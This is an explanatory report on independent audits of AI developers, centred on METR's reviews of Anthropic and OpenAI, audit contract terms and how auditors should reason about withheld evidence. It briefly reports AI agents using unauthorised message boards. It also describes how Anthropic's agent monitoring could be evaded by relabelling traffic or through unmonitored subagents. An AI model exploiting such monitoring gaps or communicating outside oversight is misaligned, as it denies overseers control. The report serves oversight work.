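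Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from internal monitoring. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions it asked during an earlier review. The table shows what the confidential material on the survey added.

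| What Anthropic published | What METR learned from non-public evidence |
|---|---|
| None of the participants believed the model met the threshold | One of the 16 never directly answered the question |
| The answers put the model below the threshold | The lowest answer on offer was a chance of under 50 percent within three months |
| The question allowed for improvements to the model's tools | The question allowed only for "modest" improvements |
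| The survey measured employees' opinions of the model | One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" |

The problem in the second row is the most serious. An employee who thought there was a 1 percent chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was a 49 percent chance, so even if all 16 had answered, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

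The missing answer was from one of five employees who at first gave a higher estimate. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card that it went back to these employees, and that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed only in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called the published summary a significant issue, and it wrote an updated version expecting Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't check whether Anthropic had pressed employees to change their answers, though it had no reason to think so.

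Some of the confidential evidence favored Anthropic. The company's analysis of how staff used the model, along with examples of the model's mistakes, gave METR meaningful extra reason to think the risk was lower.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to support it. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. An auditor reviewing an unreleased model would not have had evidence from public use.

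Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto it outright, but did neither. METR could say publicly, at any point, that the review was under way, so people could have known that a vetoed review was missing. In this respect the veto was less damaging to the public record than a silent exit, although it gave Anthropic more power over the text. METR said it hoped to limit developers to redactions in future, but in October Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of another Anthropic risk report.

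METR did not say whether Anthropic should have published the confidential evidence. The survey questions were among the most useful items and contained little that would help a competitor, so there was a good case for publishing them.

### The embedded exercise at Anthropic

One METR employee worked at Anthropic's offices for three weeks in March 2026, testing part of the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one in which an outsider gets much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. An Anthropic employee had initiated the assessment, separately from the Frontier Risk Report.

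The researcher worked with Anthropic's live internal systems. In the other reviews of Anthropic, METR relied on query access and on documents and answers that the company prepared. An evaluator working on live systems doesn't have to trust a developer's description of them or a copy built for the test.

But the terms were narrow. One person examined a subset of the monitoring over a fixed period, and METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up. The public account doesn't mention any test of how staff responded to alerts, so it can't support conclusions about that step. Developers also change their monitoring often, so findings from March may not have applied for long.

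METR and Anthropic don't appear to have agreed on a formal way to escalate a serious finding, for example to Anthropic's board, if the company failed to act on it. Anthropic did act quickly on some findings. If it hadn't, METR could have complained privately, or publicly to the extent that its agreement allowed.

METR published an account of the exercise on March 26 and further findings in the Frontier Risk Report in May. Charnock and colleagues cite the exercise as an example of an AI evaluation with redactions to protect sensitive information.

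They also warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect a good result. This is much like a silent exit, except that the company avoids bad news by never asking for a review. Regular reviews would give companies less choice about timing. Anthropic's September pledge of ongoing access should do this if the company keeps it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised evaluators employee-like access too. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, two researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

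### The four reviews compared

| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation | Automated-research review | Embedded exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| How it started | METR ran a pilot that companies could join | OpenAI asked for it | Anthropic sent METR its evidence | An Anthropic employee initiated it |
| Length | One-month assessment window | Six days on site | Nine weeks from first evidence to publication | Three weeks on site |
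| Main evidence supplied | Internal models with raw reasoning; questionnaire answers | About 1,300 transcripts; more than 70,000 messages and files; talks with nine researchers | Survey questions; internal review; written answers | Live internal monitoring systems |
| Main gap | Any company that left silently | The main model; events outside the agreed dates | Full record of follow-ups with employees | Monitoring outside the tested subset |
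| Developer's control over publication | Could redact non-public facts or leave silently; no approval of the report | Could redact non-public facts, apart from general scope and terms | Could redact or veto; did neither | Redactions to protect sensitive information |
| Effect on conclusions | Firm about the four as a group, with few comparisons between them | Strong on what happened, weak on why and how widely | METR needed outside evidence to agree | Narrow, and soon out of date |

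In its progress report, METR calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. It says the breadth and depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It also thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model at release, since agents can cause harm inside a company before any release. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026 and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

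A reader of METR's newsletter drew a less hopeful lesson from the same report: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." On this view, METR's admissions about redactions and unflattering claims reflect a limit that any voluntary evaluator will face.

The imbalance comes from access rather than money. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could easily have paid for the $400,000 of model use at OpenAI. But only the company being reviewed can provide its unreleased models and internal transcripts, while a company that dislikes METR's terms can look for another evaluator or do without one.

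METR had some bargaining power. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave up the right to approve the text, and OpenAI needed a credible outsider after the attack. But OpenAI still chose the dates and kept the right to redact, even though it had more reason than usual to make concessions. METR's dependence on the developers did not stop it from publishing conclusions that were often uncomfortable for them. That dependence may have had more effect on what METR could investigate and on which companies appeared in the Frontier Risk Report.

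## Agreeing terms on access, publication and redaction

An auditor has the most influence over an agreement before signing it. Once the work starts, the developer controls the building and the data, and the auditor can rely only on the written terms. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues go through the terms that need settling. They want leading developers to start hosting these assessments now and run them continuously.

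The case for employee-like access rests partly on what METR's evaluator found at Anthropic in March. Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and exclude it from monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that a bug left subagents, the helpers an agent starts, unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. An evaluator who could only query the model from outside would have had little chance of finding either problem. That is good evidence for employee-like access, although one person's three-week visit can't show how well a permanent team would work.

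### Scope, access and refusals

A narrow scope lets the developer plan staff time and keep unrelated work private, but the auditor needs freedom to investigate unexpected findings. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum scope of three subjects: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models behave as intended during training and use.

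Defining the scope by dates or datasets is risky, because nobody knows at the start where the evidence is. At OpenAI, the agreed dates left out weeks in which agents were already using unauthorised message boards. It is safer to agree on the questions and then use the evidence to determine which dates are relevant.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving auditors the same access as comparable employees, meaning the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what the company intends. The two sides then don't have to list every system in advance, and the auditor can judge any refusal by whether the comparable employee could open the same file.

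Parity has a weakness, though, because evaluators can't see what the employees can't. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the deactivated model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so parity wouldn't have given METR access to it either. A developer could also pick a team with few permissions as the comparison. The agreement should name the team and list anything else the auditor needs, such as the minutes of release meetings.

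Employee-like access also creates problems for the developer. Tests on live monitoring can set off false alarms, though the developer can filter these out by tagging the evaluators' traffic. Staff may accidentally reveal secrets in conversation, or say less because an outsider is listening. Internal messaging channels mix safety discussions with personal information and business strategy.

No agreement anticipates every request. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant further requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should tell the evaluator. If developers don't have to give reasons, an auditor can't tell whether a refusal is meant to protect security or to hide an embarrassing document. Developers can fairly object that agreeing too quickly might expose a system before they have protected it. A deadline of, say, five working days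 for a written reason would give them time to check. The auditor should also have the right to publish how many requests the developer refused.

### Duration and timing

A fixed period of access is easiest for a developer to accept, because the developer knows how long it must provide desks, escorts and staff. But the auditor has to guess how much time it needs before it understands the systems. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which was too short, and it got more time only because OpenAI agreed.

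A flexible review ends when the evaluators have finished the agreed tests or answered each question with enough confidence. Setting a maximum length reassures the developer. The two sides should agree beforehand on how much confidence is enough, or they may argue about it just as the findings become uncomfortable.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because developers often change their models and safeguards. They point out that American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, evaluators work at an AI company only with its permission. Evaluators who stay for months may also grow close to the company's staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review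 the findings.

If the evaluator can't work continuously, the agreement must say who decides when reviews happen. A regular schedule stops the developer from choosing a flattering moment, but also gives it time to tidy up beforehand. Surprise visits, which food inspectors use, avoid that problem but are hard to combine with vetting and escorts. A review can also follow an event, such as a serious incident or a large increase in what agents may do. The evaluator then depends on the developer to report the event, so the agreement must list these events and set a deadline for reporting them. If the timing clause is weak, the evaluator may publish an accurate report on a system the developer has already replaced.

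### Evaluators who could carry secrets to rivals

The fear that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor is a serious objection, because the same few organisations assess several rival companies. Evaluators who work on the premises overhear conversations and see systems outside their brief. They also learn how engineers approach problems, which nobody can redact from their memory.

Even a loyal evaluator can lose information to attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models. In May, attackers tried but failed to reach internal data through infrastructure METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is a reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own systems, which is easier when evaluators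 are embedded with the developer.

Reuters reports that measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting and cooling-off periods.

Company observers can stop evaluators from photographing a screen or accessing unrelated systems, but can't stop them from remembering what they saw. Activity logs on company laptops would prevent much of this misuse too. Observers also let the company see which leads the evaluators are following, and an engineer is less likely to criticise the company's safeguards with a manager in the room. An auditor could reasonably accept observers around the most sensitive systems but refuse them in staff interviews and the evaluators' own meetings.

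A cooling-off period bars an evaluator from joining a rival of the developer for some time after the assignment. American law has a similar rule for certain senior bank examiners, who can't take paid work for a year from a bank they supervised. That rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. An AI version meant to protect secrets would also have to cover the developer's competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that developers' own employees may be free to move directly to a competitor, so an evaluator under a cooling-off rule could pose less risk of taking secrets to one. But evaluation organisations recruit from a small pool, and some candidates won't want to wait a year before joining a developer.

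A ban on working at two companies at once could apply to people or to organisations. In October METR had staff inside Anthropic and was also involved in the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR could have done both with separate teams if the ban applied only to people, but a ban covering organisations would probably have forced it to choose, and the public would lose evaluators who can compare companies. Neither version restricts evaluators after an assignment ends, so a ban does little without a cooling-off period.

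Vetting has a precedent in nuclear inspections, where a state must consent to each inspector, partly to protect its industrial secrets. Background checks are reasonable for AI evaluators too. But a developer with an unlimited right to reject evaluators could keep out its critics, so it should have to give a security reason or identify a conflict of interest each time it rejects one.

A ban on individuals, a cooling-off period and good logging would together bring the risk of leaks closer to what developers already accept from their own staff. None of these measures requires control over what evaluators publish. An evaluator who wanted to pass a secret to a rival wouldn't put it in a public report, so giving developers the right to approve the report wouldn't prevent the leak.

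### Sharing without handing data over

A developer can let an auditor examine evidence without the evidence leaving the developer's systems. The auditor has to take different things on trust with each of the four methods below.

| Method | How it works | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | The auditor reads records in a locked room and takes no copies away | The developer put all the relevant records in the room |
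| Company-managed device | The auditor works on the developer's laptop, which logs activity and restricts copying | The developer doesn't use the logs to anticipate findings |
| Sampling | The auditor examines a random part of a large set | The developer supplied a complete list to draw from |
| Developer-run test | The auditor writes a test, and the developer runs it and returns the results | The developer used the right model and returned every result |

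Other fields have used secure rooms for years. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, the opposing side examines source code on the owner's secured computers without taking copies, and every inspection is logged.

Notes are the usual difficulty, because an auditor who leaves them behind can't check a draft against them later. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment's independence. One of their options is to have a third party hold the notes in escrow.

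Sampling suits material that is sensitive mainly in bulk. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research thinks this is true of reinforcement learning environments. If 5 percent of the environments reward cheating, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). However, the auditor has to draw the sample and be able to recognise an environment that rewards cheating.

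In developer-run testing, the developer runs an outside evaluator's tests on saved versions of a model while training continues, which needn't delay the release. This arrangement requires the least access, so Apollo Research sees it as a starting point for assessing models during training. But the evaluator has to reveal its questions to the developer and can't see how the developer ran the tests. The evaluator could reduce the second problem by watching a few runs in person or repeating a few itself. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

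### What evaluators may publish

The developer and the auditor can agree to publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the evidence. The less they publish, the less the developer risks by taking part. But if the public learns only that a review took place, it may assume that the developer passed.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would check a draft for errors, and would later publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others. They also describe an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings but not of the review's purpose and dates. This is better than an exit that discloses nothing, because readers would know that a review had taken place and that the developer had blocked its findings.

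In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives another reason for detailed reports. She worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", since companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could prove false. Without such claims, an evaluator's verdict is largely a judgement, and other researchers can't challenge it or build standards from it unless they see the evidence. More detail also gives a developer more to redact, so detailed reports most need a good redaction clause.

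#### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued that companies should let outsiders publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within about a week, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators.

On October 13 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to Stan, the two people said that both companies still wanted strict control until at least October 5. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

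Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that a firm new to the work needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until the firm knows the models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

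The account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed an important part of it in its reply. A right to sign off on a report gives the developer editorial control, and if the concern is that a new firm might misunderstand the models, a right to correct errors would address it. New firms are also least able to object, because they need the access to build a reputation. A new evaluator that can't get the sign-off removed should at least get an end date for it, such as the publication of its first report.

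OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey, published in July, that results from pre-release testing need its approval. OpenAI may have changed its policy since then, or may treat embedded work differently. An evaluator should get the October position in writing.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR had begun embedded work at the company. Сизов reports that the terms give Anthropic no veto and limit redactions to narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much closer to Amodei's promise than those of another METR review that month, over which Anthropic held a veto. The announcement came two days after the Reuters story, but Anthropic's talks had apparently shifted by October 8, so the story probably didn't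 cause the change.

### When a developer may redact

Even with full editorial control, an evaluator shouldn't publish the details of an unfixed security flaw. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving developers a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps control of the report and states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. They describe a similar proposal from Amodei, under which a company could remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

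An unfavourable finding can itself be commercially sensitive. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, and a report of poor safeguards could affect the share price. A better test for redaction is how publication would cause harm. A developer has good reason to redact a training method that a rival could copy, but not a finding that would only make investors think less of the company.

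A weak redaction clause leaves readers with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it, as in METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic's research. METR could say how much had been redacted, which helped readers decide how much weight to give the conclusion but didn't let them check it.

The clause should also say who settles disagreements. If the developer decides, it can interpret the categories of redactable material too broadly. But if the evaluator decides and mistakenly publishes a secret, the disclosure can't be undone. A referee chosen by both sides at the outset is a reasonable compromise, provided the disputed passage stays out of the report until the referee has read it.

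### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its conclusions, even if nobody at the developer asks it to.

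The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for embedded work. Charnock and colleagues report that, under these conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and take no payment or other reward that depends on the outcome. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also set conditions in the same month for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic.

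A developer could pay an auditor a modest fixed fee without breaking the forum's conditions. Other business between them could be a significant commercial tie, so the auditor should disclose that as well as the fee. If Anthropic also counts Accenture as a new firm, Anthropic would be both paying for the reports and signing them off, which would break the condition on editorial control.

If the last instalment of the auditor's fee is due only when the developer accepts the report, the developer has something close to a veto. Requiring the developer to pay in advance, with no refund if it ends the review early, avoids this.

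Refusing fees doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict it can't resolve, but it also accepts access and free model use from the companies. Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) reports that sceptics think competitors wouldn't accept METR as an evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A large consultancy depends less on any one client, but may have less experience of testing models for dangerous behaviour. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

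Pooled funding would help much less if developers still chose their own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its published criteria sensibly include expertise and independence and rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

An independent fund could appoint the evaluator instead, or the developer could choose from a list that someone else maintains. Olson reports that people with ties to Washington are thinking of starting evaluation firms. More firms would ease the shortage of evaluators, but would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, which limits how close they get to the developer, but each new team then has to learn the developer's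 systems from scratch.

### Legal protection and escalation

Evaluators try to make systems fail, and they may publish findings that the developer dislikes. A contractual safe harbour is the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Developers reasonably want the protection to lapse if an evaluator goes beyond that scope, so both sides need to define the scope precisely. The effects of a weak clause are hard to see from outside, because an evaluator worried about a lawsuit may skip a test or tone down a paragraph.

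Lawsuits could expose sensitive material that a developer shares with an evaluator, so the developer needs protection. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could similarly order an AI evaluator to hand over its files. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The agreement shouldn't limit an evaluator's legal right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

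Escalation terms set out who must deal with a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, to answer for the developer's response. If that person plays down the problem or lacks the authority to fix it, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reporting to a government would be the last resort, though Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

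An escalation clause also needs a deadline. Without one, a developer can keep a finding "under review" until the assignment ends. For example, the clause could give the evaluators the right to write to the board if a serious finding has gone 30 days without a written answer.

### A model clause on redaction

The clause below uses the test of how harm would come about, and sends disputes to a referee.

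> The developer has ten working days to read the report before publication. It may point out errors, and the evaluator decides whether to correct them. The developer may remove a passage only if publishing it would help an attacker, give a competitor a technical advantage, reveal another person's or company's confidential information, or disclose legally privileged advice. It may not remove a passage for making the developer look bad. The developer must give the evaluator a written reason for each removal. The evaluator will mark each removal in the report and state the type of reason. It may also say whether it agrees and whether the missing passage affects its conclusions, without revealing what the passage contained. If the evaluator disagrees, the referee named in this agreement will read the passage and decide within ten working days. The evaluator may publish the rest of the report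 in the meantime. If the developer doesn't reply in time, the evaluator may publish the full report. The developer has no other right to change, delay or stop publication. The evaluator may always publish the dates, scope and terms of the review.

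## Checking what was supplied and reasoning about what was not

Good contract terms don't guarantee that auditors will receive everything they request, and many auditors have no contract. An auditor who gets no reply, or who asks for 40 files and gets 30, has to decide how much the missing data matters. Economists have long studied the similar problem of how buyers should treat a seller who keeps quiet about the quality of the goods.

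### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller leaves the label blank, a buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

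A reader who applied this reasoning to Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed just under two, which matches the company's private estimate.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the same result to Paul Milgrom, who also published in 1981. Economists call it unravelling, because sellers disclose one after another. Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and publishing the results would earn them safety ratings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Readers know the five ratings but not which developer would get which, so they give each developer that stays silent the average rating of the silent group.

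| Ratings of the silent developers | Rating that readers give for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer is left, and readers know exactly what its silence means.

#### When disclosure has a cost

In practice, disclosure takes staff time and can expose trade secrets or create legal risk. Suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 30 rating points, so that a developer discloses only if its rating minus 30 is higher than the average rating of the silent group. The developer rated 100 would keep 70, which is above the average of 50 for all five developers, so it discloses. This lowers the silent group's average to 37.5, and the developer rated 75, which would keep 45, then discloses too. The other three average 25. The developer rated 50 would keep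 only 20 by disclosing, so it stays silent along with the two worst, and readers can no longer tell a middling developer from a dangerous one.

The same numbers allow a second stable outcome. If readers expected the developer rated 50 to disclose, they would rate silence at 12.5, and that developer would then prefer to disclose and keep 20. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that when both outcomes are possible, the one with more silence is more plausible. Every developer that stays silent in that outcome is better off than in the other, so each has a reason to encourage readers to interpret silence generously. An auditor would prefer the second outcome but shouldn't count on it.

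A small burden doesn't have this effect. If the burden of disclosing were 10 points instead of 30, the developers rated 50 and 25 would both disclose in turn, and only the worst would stay silent. In this example, that happens with any burden below 12.5 points. An auditor can therefore learn more from a refusal by making the request easier to answer. Refusing to share ten redacted transcripts is more suspicious than refusing to share 160 unredacted ones.

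The cost of disclosure also differs between companies, and outsiders can't see it. A developer rated 100 would stay silent if disclosure took away 90 points, because it would keep only 10. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted a model with hidden costs of this kind to company managers' earnings forecasts. Many of those forecasts contained bad news, which older models with one known cost can't explain. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely. Earnings forecasts are very different from safety tests, but the finding is a reason not to treat every silent company alike. One developer that declined to report to the 2025 transparency index, for example, said its team was too busy.

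#### When the evidence may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't hurt the business. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, Dye's answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager who withholds bad news may appear to have nothing to report.

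Suppose disclosure is free again, but each of the five developers has only a 50 percent chance of having run the test. A developer that hasn't run it must stay silent, and readers would give it the overall average of 50. If developers with results of 0 and 25 also stay silent, the average rating for silence is about 39. Both get a higher rating this way than by disclosing, while a developer with a result of 50 still does better by disclosing. Doubt about whether the test was run therefore raises the rating for silence from 0 to about 39.

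Before asking for a test's results, an auditor should ask whether the developer ran the test. Once the developer has confirmed that results exist, it can't refuse the request by saying there are none. If it says it never ran the test, the auditor has still learned something important.

Unravelling also depends on claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing, which a patient could verify, with the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model "does not meaningfully increase risk" is closer to the second kind, so a bad developer can make it as easily as a good one. Unravelling also requires readers to know who stayed silent, which they can't when a developer makes a silent exit from a review.

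### How readers treat silence in experiments

People may not treat silence as bad news even when they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were right on average.

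Auditors seldom learn whether they were right to trust a developer that didn't share its results, because withheld results often never become public. An auditor who has trusted ten such developers may not find out how many of them were hiding unfavorable results.

Partial disclosure causes a similar mistake. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be especially suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two, but receivers didn't become more suspicious. Most AI companies in the 2025 transparency index published capability results with their models but not risk results, and a reader impressed by the capability results may forget to ask about the risk results.

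Professional auditors may be more sceptical than people in a laboratory game. But the public also reads auditors' reports, and many of those readers are likely to ignore missing evidence if the auditor mentions it only in an appendix.

### When part of the data arrives

Suppose an auditor asks for all 40 runs of a test and gets 30, and the model behaved dangerously in 3 of those 30. The 10 percent rate in the supplied runs holds for all 40 only if the missing runs resemble them, and the developer may have chosen which runs to supply.

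The auditor can avoid that assumption by working out the two extremes. If none of the ten missing runs were dangerous, the rate was 3 out of 40, or 7.5 percent. If all ten were, it was 13 out of 40, or 32.5 percent. In general, with *N* runs requested, *m* missing and *k* dangerous among those supplied:

*k*/*N* ≤ rate ≤ (*k* + *m*)/*N*

The width of the range is *m*/*N*, the share of runs that are missing, which is 25 percentage points here. Reading the 30 transcripts more carefully won't narrow it.

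Whether such a wide range matters depends on the developer's threshold for concern. The rate of dangerous runs is above a 5 percent threshold and below a 40 percent one whatever the missing runs contain, so in either case the auditor doesn't need to argue about them. At a threshold of 20 percent, the result depends on the missing runs. For the rate across all 40 runs to reach 20 percent, five of the ten missing runs would have to be dangerous, a rate five times that of the runs the auditor has seen. That would be surprising if the developer lost the files at random, but quite possible if it chose which ones to withhold.

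These figures describe only the 40 runs. The model's underlying rate is even less certain, because another 40 runs would give somewhat different results. Adding a 95 percent margin for chance at each end widens the range to between about 3 and 48 percent.

#### Evidence that narrows the range

An auditor may be able to narrow the range without getting all ten missing files.

| Further evidence | Range for the rate |
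|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 32.5% |
| Server logs show that six of the missing runs crashed before the model did anything | 8.8% to 20.6% |
| The auditor picks five of the missing runs at random, and none is dangerous | 7.5% to 20% |
| An automated grader's results for all ten show no dangerous behaviour | 7.5%, if the grader is right |

In the second row, the six crashed runs produced no result, so the auditor can drop them and work with the other 34. It should first check that the model didn't cause the crashes, because breaking the test environment may be the behavior the test is meant to detect.

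The random sample is more useful than the third row suggests. If four or more of the ten missing runs were dangerous, a random five would include at least one of them about 98 percent of the time. If none of the five is dangerous, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 15 percent, but certain only that it is no higher than 20 percent. The auditor can't draw the 15 percent conclusion if the developer picks the five runs.

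For the last row, the auditor can test the grader on the 30 runs it already has. If the grader misses any of the three dangerous ones, its results for the missing runs are worth little. But catching all three isn't strong evidence that the grader is reliable, since a grader that misses half of all dangerous runs would still catch all three about one time in eight.

The developer's explanation for missing data is also evidence, if the auditor can check it. If a developer withholds ten transcripts because they contain customer data, that is a reason to redact them, but it doesn't explain why the developer can't say how many were dangerous.

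### The lowest of several runs

A developer can also mislead an auditor who doesn't know that anything is missing. Suppose a developer runs the same dangerous-capability test ten times, and every run is equally valid. The model's true score is 50 percent, and luck typically moves each run's score about 3 points up or down (a standard error of 3 points). If the developer publishes only the lowest score, that score will average about 45 percent.

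The gap grows with the number of runs, but more and more slowly. The figures below are for independent runs with normally distributed chance variation.

| Runs made | Average lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 46.5% |
| 10 | 45.4% |
| 20 | 44.4% |
| 50 | 43.3% |

If the developer admits to ten runs but shares only the lowest score, the auditor can add back about 4.6 points, or 1.54 standard errors. The auditor can't make any correction without knowing the number of runs.

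Economists treat selective disclosure as a separate problem from silence. In an experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, senders chose which pieces of true evidence to show from a larger pool, and the results fit the theory's main predictions. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) covers the harder case, which most auditors face, where outsiders don't know how many pieces of evidence the sender has.

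#### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private variants of a model there and published only the score of the one they preferred. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models. It also identified ten from Google on the main leaderboard, and found none from academic laboratories.

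They also tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

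Arena, as the organisation behind the leaderboard is now called, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and had nothing to do with real scores. It estimated that testing 50 variants raises the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new users vote. It said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, by Arena's count.

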